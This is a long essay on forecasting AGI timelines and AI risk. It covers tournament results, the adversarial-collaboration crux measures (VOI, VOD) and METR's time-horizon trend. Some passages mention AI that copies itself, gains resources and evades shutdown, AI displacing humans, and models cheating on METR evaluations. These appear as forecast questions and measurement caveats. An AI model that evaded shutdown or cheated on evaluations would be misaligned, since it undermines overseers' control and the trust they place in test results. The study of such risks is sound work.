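The tournament's organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), propose a psychological explanation for these results in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Four months of debate, with rewards for good arguments, changed hardly anyone's mind. That would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they mostly looked for evidence that supported what they already thought. On this account, the prospect of an embarrassing mistake keeps people in check when the answer is due within a couple of years, as with forecasts for 2024, but not when they are forecasting for 2100.

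Karger and colleagues found that the people who believed most strongly in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated how high others' long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

Alternatively, people may have different but sincere models of AI progress that give similar results early and different results later. Karger raised this possibility too. He said that if the future holds either a flat line or an exponential curve, it is very hard to tell which when you are still near the beginning.

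Forecasters who disagree about the long run can make nearly identical forecasts for years. Suppose that some measure of AI's usefulness stands at 1 in 2022. One forecaster thinks it will double every year. The other thinks it will follow an S-shaped curve, growing at almost the same rate at first but levelling off at 1,000. Their forecasts are 4.00 and 3.99 for 2024, and 32 and 31 for 2027, a gap too small for most real measurements to detect. For 2032 they are 1,024 and 506, and for 2037 they are about 33,000 and 970. If both forecasters are already reporting what their models imply, rewarding accuracy would not bring their 2037 forecasts together.

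Extreme long-run forecasts combined with ordinary short-run ones are therefore weak evidence for the psychological account, because models that forecasters sincerely hold would produce the same pattern. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is probably not far above 1. The other finding is slightly better evidence, because a person who reasons mainly to support a favourite conclusion might well overestimate how many others share it. But people who have reached a view honestly often make the same mistake, so this evidence is also weak.

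There is also evidence that people's long-run probabilities are easy to move. The institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people the actual probabilities of some very rare events, and their median fell to one in 30 million. When the institute later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people picked the lowest probability on the new list. As of the 2024 interview, nobody had tried this on the experts or the superforecasters, who are presumably more used to small probabilities. The experiment shows that a probability given for 2100 can depend heavily on how the question is asked, but not that people exaggerate because no one can yet prove them wrong.

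We can't tell which side is wrong from whether forecasters feared embarrassment. The superforecasters' 0.38% was as safe from correction as the experts' 3%. If a distant forecast date lets worried people's estimates drift upwards, it may equally let unworried people's estimates drift towards zero.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the feedback but keeping the forecast date the same. Researchers could ask two randomly chosen groups for the chance of some AI outcome by 2050, and tell one group that a respected panel will publicly grade its reasoning next year. If this moved extreme forecasts towards the middle, it would support Karger and colleagues, while if it made no difference, the sincere-model explanation would look better. The tournament can't provide this comparison because its shorter-term questions both resolved sooner and offered stronger rewards.

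Another test would be to follow the same people over time. Someone with a sincere model of explosive growth should keep an unusual forecast for 2035 when 2035 is only two years away, unless events have gone against the model. If fear of embarrassment restrains people, they should move towards the average as the date approaches, even without new evidence. Forecasters with sincere models should also be able to say roughly when their forecasts will diverge and which earlier results would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up study that asked for such results. The answer to one of the best near-term questions was expected to close only about one point of a 20-point gap.

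The choice between these explanations matters for AGI timelines mainly in the long run. If people exaggerate because nobody can check them, some of the disagreement about AGI should fade as the dates get closer. If their models differ, the disagreement will last until the models begin to give different forecasts. Either way, results from the next year or two may do little to show who is right.

### The first 38 answers

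In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with what had happened. It had answers to 38 of the 172 questions, though the 172 probably counts each date in a multi-part question separately. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI. Three of these, the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, had also featured in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet. The fourth, QuALITY, consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text.

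| Actual result on | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the experts' view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 | 70% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 | 78% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 | 68% |
| Mathematical Olympiad (gold, July 2025) | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 79% |

On average, experts had given these four outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI's abilities, superforecasters much more than experts. The experts' probability for an Olympiad gold was close to the 8% Christiano had given in his bet with Yudkowsky.

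These ratios are much further from 1 than the 1.14 in the earlier invented example because the two groups gave the outcomes clearly different probabilities. Multiplying all four ratios would overstate the evidence, since the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four outcomes.

But the results in the table favour experts over superforecasters, not directly short timelines over long ones or worried people over unworried ones. The most concerned third probably included some superforecasters, and the least concerned third some experts. The expert forecasts on AI questions also came from AI specialists, while the concerned third could include a biologist who feared AI but knew little about benchmarks. The experts did give higher probabilities of extinction from AI on average, so the two groupings must overlap. Still, if people's benchmark forecasts depended mainly on how closely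 they followed AI research, the ratio could be 3.7 between experts and superforecasters but close to 1 between the most and least concerned thirds.

The experts also had earlier dates for advanced AI, so their success on the benchmarks should count a little in favour of shorter timelines. The effect is small because the experts' date was 2046 and the other group's was 2060. Someone who gave the two groups equal weight would have started at about 2053. After an Olympiad gold raised their weight on the experts to 79%, a crude weighted average would be about 2049. Even complete trust in the experts would have brought them only to 2046, which in 2022 was still a long timeline.

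AI progress surprised both groups, which may be a more important lesson than the ratio and isn't reflected in it. A forecaster who gave the actual results an average chance of one in four has reason to wonder what else they have underestimated, and may want to shorten their timeline by more than this calculation suggests.

### Equal accuracy and a hard baseline

The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between a median forecaster and one who beats 57% of the field.

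Part of the reason is that experts did worse on clean energy. Renewable hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists had expected faster progress than generalists in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI results are therefore a poor basis for concluding that specialists generally forecast better.

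Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was about that of a participant at the 3rd percentile. Yet the typical participant couldn't beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The institute's explanation was that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and many others were about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' answers raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

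This fits Yudkowsky and Christiano's search for a bet, in which they found that they would both extend the same graphs. If extending the existing trend forecasts the next two years as well as a thoughtful person does, then a theory about what will happen in 2050 can't be adding much to the forecast. That probably applies better to slow-moving quantities than to AI, where many participants underestimated how fast progress would be. The institute reported the simple methods' performance across all subjects, so those figures don't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results.

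The institute also checked whether the best short-run forecasters had different long-run views from the rest. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so short-run accuracy gave no reason to trust one side over the other.

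Karger had predicted something like this in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, months before the institute scored the questions. He pointed out that the scores might not be very informative because there had been little short-run disagreement. When two groups give similar answers, they get similar scores whatever happens. The near-zero correlation therefore partly repeats the earlier finding, so it isn't a second, independent reason to think that near-term evidence is uninformative.

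The test is also rather blunt, because someone who forecast AI benchmarks very well and hydrogen prices very badly could get an average score. For AGI timelines, it would be more relevant to compare each person's accuracy on the AI questions alone with the date they gave for advanced AI. Even that comparison would rest on a small sample, because only a few AI questions resolved and the same burst of progress drove all of them. A correlation near zero in these data is compatible with a modest real one.

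### Nick Bostrom in 2030

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. It covers US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output from software and information services. These measures are closer than benchmark scores to what AGI would change, and five more years should give the predictions of different models of AI progress more time to diverge.

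One question is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. With those numbers, a "yes" would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and raise a 50% belief in the experts' view to 90%. But they made these forecasts before GPT-4, and many of them would probably go higher now. A "yes" would also depend on what Bostrom was willing to call AGI.

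A "no" would be very weak evidence against the experts' view. Experts gave it a 91% chance and superforecasters 99%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.92, and a 50% belief in the experts' view would fall to 48%. A single year without AGI produced the same shift in the earlier example, whereas this "no" would have taken more than seven years to arrive.

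## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: looking for questions that would change minds

The tournament's organisers wrote its questions themselves, and the early answers did little to show who was right about the long run. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people who disagreed about AI to find the near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. This is called an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work out together, in advance, what evidence should change each side's mind.

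As in the tournament, the institute grouped people by their view of AI risk rather than by their timelines. But its method for measuring how good a question is works for any disagreement, and participants also answered some questions about timing.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of eleven people. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the 2022 tournament, all of whom had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the institute expected them to put it above 10%. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project.

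The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 quick questions, which participants spent about ten minutes on, and four longer ones, which took about an hour. All but one would resolve by 2030. For each crux, participants gave the chance that it would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The institute used those two numbers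 and the participant's starting forecast to calculate the chance of catastrophe if it didn't happen.

Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. The debate may have had little to do with this, because GPT-4 had just come out and three of the six said they were less worried because governments and the public were starting to respond.

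Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Small changes of mind are also common in projects like this. Isch, Clark and Tetlock surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects (*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, 2025). About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

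### Two measures of a crux

A good crux has to be uncertain, because people can't expect to learn much from an answer they're already sure of. It also has to be important, meaning that the answer could change their view of the larger question. The institute combined the two requirements in a single number, the value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast of the larger question.

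It starts from a standard way of measuring the distance between two forecasts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a forecast that moves from q to p:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Suppose a scoring rule gives forecasters the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. KL(p, q) is how much better someone who now believes p expects to score with p than with the old forecast q. With C for the crux and U for the larger question, here an AI catastrophe by 2100:

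VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × KL(P(U given not-C), P(U))

The logarithms are base 10. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a rise from 15% to 18%.

In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, Alice puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The sizes of these two changes are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. If an oracle told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen, the VOI would be 0.217, so this crux has about 2% of the oracle's value. The concerned group's best questions did about as well.

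A question can have a high VOI for two people without bringing them any closer together. To measure that, the institute used the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much the answer is expected to shrink the disagreement between two people. For forecasts a and b, the size of the disagreement is:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

This adds up what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. Then:

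VOD = D now − [w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if it doesn't]

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. It is the geometric mean of their odds for C, converted back to a probability. A question is a convergent crux if its VOD is positive and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative, meaning that the answer would be expected to widen the gap.

### Blake and Yael

The best convergent crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

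There were 121 ways to pair a skeptic with a concerned participant. On this question, the middle pair was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

| | Now | If the evaluator finds these abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's probability of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's probability of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
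| Gap on the logarithmic measure, D | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which makes the compromise weight 22.17%. The expected value of D after the answer is 0.2217 × 0.696 + 0.7783 × 0.401, or 0.466, which is 5.35% less than 0.493. Rosenberg and colleagues applied the same percentage reduction to the 22.7-point gap and reported an expected gap of 21.48 points. Averaging the point gaps directly gives about 21.7. On either calculation, the answer to one of the best questions that 22 people found in eight weeks would narrow the gap by about one point on average.

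A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael's estimate would rise by almost eight points and Blake's by only 0.02. The gap between them is expected to narrow only because a "no" would make Yael somewhat less worried and hardly change Blake's view.

The two of them would also disagree about whether the question was likely to narrow the gap between their forecasts. By conservation of expected evidence, Yael's forecast, averaged over the two answers using Yael's own probabilities, must equal the current 22.9%, so Yael expects the gap in points to stay the same on average. Blake expects Yael's forecast to fall on average, and the gap to shrink to about 20.9 points, only because Blake thinks a "no" is more likely than Yael does.

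This is true of any pair. If two people give a crux the same probability, each person's forecast after the answer will on average equal their forecast now, so the average gap between them can't be smaller than the present gap. (It can be larger if one of the answers would reverse which of them has the higher forecast.) The same holds for the logarithmic measure. So two people who agree on the chance of a near-term result can't expect it to bring them closer together, however much each would learn from it. If one answer narrows the gap, the other has to widen it by enough to compensate.

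The institute's data fit this, as far as medians can show. The two groups had the same median on three cruxes: a theoretical solution to the alignment problem (5%), Americans coming to see AI as one of the country's most important problems (5%), and a partisan split over AI in the United States (20%). None of the three had a positive VOD for the middle pair.

It also applies to any larger question, including when AGI will arrive. If someone with a short timeline and someone with a long one give the same probability to a benchmark result in 2027, neither should expect that result to reduce their disagreement about whether AGI will arrive by 2040.

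The question would do more to reduce disagreement between people who differed more on how likely the evaluator's finding was. Riley, in the concerned group, gave the finding a 55% chance and the skeptic Flint gave it 1%, so the answer would be expected to remove 23% of their disagreement. The question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, far more than any other question, but for some pairs the answer would make no difference or increase the disagreement. Some concerned participants thought a "yes" would be mildly reassuring, since it would mean that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem in time.

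### Code, growth and other weak cruxes

Much public argument about AI concerns its capabilities and economic effects, but most questions on those subjects were poor cruxes. The table gives six questions with each group's median probability. The likelihood ratios show how far each answer would favour the concerned group's near-term forecasts over the skeptics'. The last two columns give the median VOI as a percentage of an oracle's value.

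| By 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no | VOI, concerned | VOI, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | 65% | 70% | 0.93 | 1.17 | 0.48% | 0.00% |
| US economy grows at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AI with a robot body assembles a complicated model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.84 | 0.46% | 0.00% |
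| AI, unasked, writes and releases software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 5 | 0.92 | 0.40% | 0.03% |
| Computing needed to match the best score on a major benchmark falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 0.87 | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Evaluator finds AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 | 0.76 | 1.35% | 0.90% |

The two groups agreed most clearly on the coding question, with the skeptics thinking AI slightly more likely to succeed than the concerned group did. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 25% if AI could write such code and 16% if it couldn't. The skeptics' median was 0.12% either way. A question on whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was no more informative.

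The low VOI figures don't apply to timelines. Someone who expects AI to become a superb programmer and stay under control has no reason to fear catastrophe more when the programs work, but might well expect AGI sooner than before. The probabilities of 65% and 70% are still relevant, because they are forecasts of AI progress whichever larger question one has in mind. If people with short and long timelines were this close on coding, AI's success at it would do very little to settle their disagreement.

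The groups weren't close on the other five questions, so some near-term questions do separate them. This complicates the picture of near-term agreement from the tournament. The two results probably differ because the institute had picked people from the two ends of the debate and the participants had looked for questions that would split them. If an evaluator had found the three abilities, someone who gave the concerned group's forecasts a 50% chance of being the better ones should have raised that to 96%.

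However, both medians put "no" as the more likely answer to all five questions. A "no" from the evaluator would lower the same person's estimate only to 43%, and a "no" to any of the other four would lower it less. Forecasters could see in 2023 which answers would change their estimates most, but they thought they probably wouldn't get those answers.

The growth question was one of six that had no value for the median person in either group. More than half of the participants on each side thought it had little to do with AI risk, and many thought 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising. One participant pointed out that the US economy had grown faster than that in each year from 1997 to 2000. Growth that fast could happen without AI, so it wouldn't be strong evidence for short timelines either.

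Participants disagreed far more about whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year up to 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. The lowest forecast in the concerned group, 15%, was above the highest among the skeptics, 11.2%. This was the most informative question for the concerned group, about 9% as informative as an oracle, but its answer might not be known until 2070.

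Even then, the participants would have disagreed about what such growth meant for the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Some argued that AI able to drive that much growth must be fairly controllable, and others that it must be close to being dangerous. This ambiguity mostly disappears for timelines, because growth on that scale would be strong evidence that something like AGI had arrived, whether or not it was safe.

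### Answers that widen the gap

The strongest divergent crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their probability of an AI catastrophe had halved. The concerned group's median forecast was 6% if the researchers became less worried and 32% if they didn't, while most skeptics wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all. One skeptic, under the alias Gus, wrote, "They seem to think very differently to me."

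The middle pair here were Riley, who gave catastrophe a 30% chance, and Claire, who gave it one in a billion. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would change their minds, and Claire thought 1%. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire's would stay the same either way. Since both thought the researchers were much more likely not to change their minds, the pair's disagreement was expected to grow by about 10% on the institute's measure.

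When the skeptic hardly moves, a question will be convergent if the worried person thinks the alarming answer is more likely than the skeptic does, as Yael did with the evaluator's finding, and divergent if the worried person thinks the reassuring answer is more likely, as Riley did with the researchers. Another divergent question was whether the United States would adopt at least four of twelve proposed AI policies. The concerned group gave this a 65% chance and the skeptics 15%. Every concerned participant would have been less worried if it happened, and the answer was expected to widen the middle pair's disagreement by about 7%.

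News can therefore widen a disagreement between two people without either of them reasoning badly. The absence of Barnett's dishwashing robot in 2030 could have done this for AGI timelines, because it would have changed Barnett's timeline but not those of readers who thought the robot irrelevant.

The best question for the skeptics was also about people on their own side. It was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up, which seems right. But this makes these questions much less useful than they look, because they don't identify the evidence and each side trusts different people to recognise it. A timeline forecaster who promises to update when respected colleagues do has the same problem.

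### 2045 and 2450

The collaboration's most direct evidence on timelines came from a survey that one of the participants suggested. The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to AGI in the usual sense. The skeptics gave it a 90% chance of being developed by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%.

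Respondents also estimated when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, and three of the eleven skeptics said never.

These answers are about different events, so the 405-year gap isn't a gap in AGI timelines. The survey doesn't show how far apart those timelines were, because a probability for 2100 doesn't fix a median. If the skeptics thought powerful AI had the same chance of arriving each year until it was built, 90% by 2100 would imply a median of about 2046. If they expected little before 2060 and fast progress after that, the median could be in the 2070s. The concerned group presumably expected powerful AI before their 2045 date for displacement, with some chance that nobody would ever build it.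 The two groups' AGI medians could have been from about a decade to several decades apart.

The skeptics expected such a long delay between powerful AI and displacement for several reasons. Some important jobs might still need people even when AI could do 95% of cognitive work, as had happened with self-driving cars. AI might also gain physical skills, which it would need to control resources, much later than mental ones. Companies and governments might hold AI back too. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 but it wouldn't be widely used, because of cost, deliberate policy or something else. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

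The concerned group thought AGI would speed up AI research and could act through people and computers without needing robots. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what happens after AGI. Progress before AGI is some evidence of how fast research is moving, but little evidence of whether the last 5% of tasks will take two years or two hundred.

The displacement question is hard to interpret, though. It isn't obvious how to count a world where people take nearly all their decisions on the advice of AI but could still overrule it, and some skeptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually. A few participants didn't regard displacement as bad. The skeptic group had only eleven people, three of whom answered "never", so its median of 2450 is mainly evidence that the typical skeptic thought displacement was very far off.

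Much of the disagreement about risk was also about timing. The survey covered a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these happening in the next thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. The concerned group assigned 35% to the years before 2100 and 1% to the years after 2200, while the skeptics assigned 7.6% to the years before 2100 and 20% to the years after 2200.

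The authors published a later account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), in *Risk Analysis*. It covers two studies. In its abstract, on the Wharton School's page *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, both groups' estimates of extreme negative outcomes over the following centuries are again 30–40%. According to the abstract, neither group changed its long-term risk estimates, which is a slightly stronger claim than the earlier fall from 25% to 20% would suggest. The abstract includes no revised medians for 2100 and no new figure for the best crux.

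### How far to trust the numbers

The 5.35% figure is less precise than it looks. It comes from one pair, and with only 22 participants the institute couldn't reliably rank many of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the results, also notes that participants' probabilities of catastrophe changed during the study. Yael started from 22.9% on the evaluator question but from 17.5% on the model-car question, a 5.4-point difference that is about five times the narrowing the best crux was expected to produce.

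Ten minutes may also be too short for a question like "how worried would you be if this happened?" Participants forecast one crux both quickly and at length. It asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. In the quick version, if this happened, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe rose to 37%. After about an hour's thought it was 17%, lower than their starting point. One concerned participant said 90% and another said 6%.

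The institute threw out 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, because they were incoherent. A person who gives catastrophe a 1% chance, for example, can't also say that a crux has a 20% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 10%, because those two numbers imply at least a 2% chance of catastrophe. The small number of incoherent forecasts is reassuring, but a coherent forecast can still be a bad guide to how someone will respond when the event happens.

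Concerned participants often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, but during the same eight weeks a few of them became substantially less worried because AI had started getting politicians' attention. If people misjudge their own reactions by that much, the true VOI of these questions could be well above or below the calculated one.

Each participant's own best question looked better than the group's best. The median concerned participant's best question was worth about 5% as much as an oracle, and the median skeptic's almost 10%. These figures are probably overestimates, because when someone answers more than thirty questions quickly, the top-scoring question is likely to be one where a hasty answer raised the score.

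The wording of a crux can also make two people seem to disagree when they don't. Evading shutdown could mean renting space from several cloud companies so that a copy survives, or breaking into secure computers. A worried participant may have imagined something like the break-in, while a skeptic may have imagined a technicality like the rented space. If both had seen the same event, they might have updated by similar amounts.

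The skeptics' very low starting forecasts limited how far any question could be expected to move them. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to being above 1% later. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if the evaluator found the three abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance. Timeline forecasts are usually less extreme. Someone with a median of 2060 might give AGI by 2040 a 20% chance, and could reasonably expect some piece of evidence to change that a lot. So a good crux for timelines might be expected to close more than 5% of a disagreement.

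The institute also didn't ask what participants would believe if several cruxes came out the same way. Several surprises could close much more of the gap than any one of them, or only a little more if they all had the same cause. The 5.35% estimate covers only one question, and nobody knows how much of the gap would close once all the questions due by 2030 were answered.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who disagree a lot probably won't find a single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because if one existed, they would already disagree less. This is plausible but not logically necessary, as their own hypothetical example shows. One person gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and another gives it 40%, but both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and to below 1% if it didn't. They put the chance of that growth at 1% and 44% respectively,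 so the answer would remove almost all of their disagreement by 2030, but neither has any reason to give way before then.

The real participants disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030, so they weren't like the invented pair. Two people with different timelines are more like that pair if one expects AGI by 2030 and the other thinks that very unlikely.

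## The task-length trend: the same data, different distances to AGI

People arguing about AGI timelines are more likely to cite a chart from METR, the AI evaluation group, than a crux. The chart shows the length of task that AI can complete growing exponentially. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) called it a Rorschach test, because technology optimists had used it to argue that AGI was close and people worried about safety had used it to argue that disaster was close. People with long timelines can accept the same data. This dispute is directly about when AGI will come, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's two studies require inferring timelines from views about risk.

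### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer could score. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones takes about eight hours and involves making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

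Skilled professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Kwa and colleagues then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. A model's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours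 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days) since 2019. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate but was four to six times shorter. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

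### From two hours to a working week

AI has since moved ahead of that trend.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| o3 (April 2025) | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a working week |

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By March, she thought this much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The horizon of a working week, about 40 hours, comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,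 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The measurements became less reliable as the models improved. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the tasks and few long tasks remained to distinguish it from a stronger model. When METR enlarged the test in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. By May, it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In June, METR found that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated.

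The November update helps by adding much longer tasks, but the times humans need for most of them are estimates. The test can still show that the latest models are well ahead of those from a year ago, but a time horizon measured at 40 hours could easily be 20 or 80. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above" its predecessor on checkable work. METR based this mainly on a task about speeding up the training of a small language model and on what Anthropic had told it, and did not rely on a time horizon.

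### A month of work or a thousand years of it

Even with perfect measurements, people could disagree about how long a horizon AGI needs. The time left until a given horizon is:

time left = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the current horizon is one hour, roughly the level of early 2025, and doubles every seven months. One person thinks AI that can do a month's work is AGI, which is 7.4 doublings, or 4.3 years, away. Another thinks AGI must be able to do the work of a large organisation, such as a project that takes 200 skilled people five years. That is 1,000 work-years, or about 2 million hours, and is 20.9 doublings, or 12.2 years, away.

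In early 2025, one of these two people would have predicted AGI in 2029 and the other in 2037. They would have agreed about every point already on the chart and every point for the next four years. Each new model that landed on the line would therefore have been equally likely under both views (a likelihood ratio of 1), and no result from METR's test before 2029 could have favoured either.

The same calculation from a 40-hour horizon in late 2026 gives earlier dates:

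| Current horizon | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Time to 2 million hours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 months | 4.3 years | 12.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 40 hours | 7 months | 1.2 years | 9.1 years | 7.9 years |
| 40 hours | 3.6 months | 7 months | 4.7 years | 4.1 years |

The gap doesn't depend on the current horizon. A month and a thousand years are always 13.5 doublings apart, so progress along the line brings both dates closer but doesn't narrow the gap. Faster doubling shrinks it, but still doesn't show which of the two is right about what AGI requires.

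They will get some evidence when AI reaches a one-month horizon, which at the current pace would be around the middle of 2027. If companies can then hand most month-long office projects to AI, the first person looks right; otherwise, that person has to raise the threshold. Some evidence is available already, since anyone can check whether AI with a one-week horizon does a week's work.

The distance to AGI also depends on how reliable AI has to be. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, AI will reach a given task length at 80% reliability 2.3 doublings later than at 50%, or about eight months at the current pace. By the same curve, 99% reliability would come 7.7 doublings after 50%, a little over two years. The 99% figure is only a rough guide, because METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, with almost no errors in them.

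None of this leads to a long timeline. At 3.6 months per doubling, task length would double about 77 more times by 2050, making it far longer than any human project. People who expect AGI around then must therefore think either that the trend will slow or that task length is the wrong thing to measure.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

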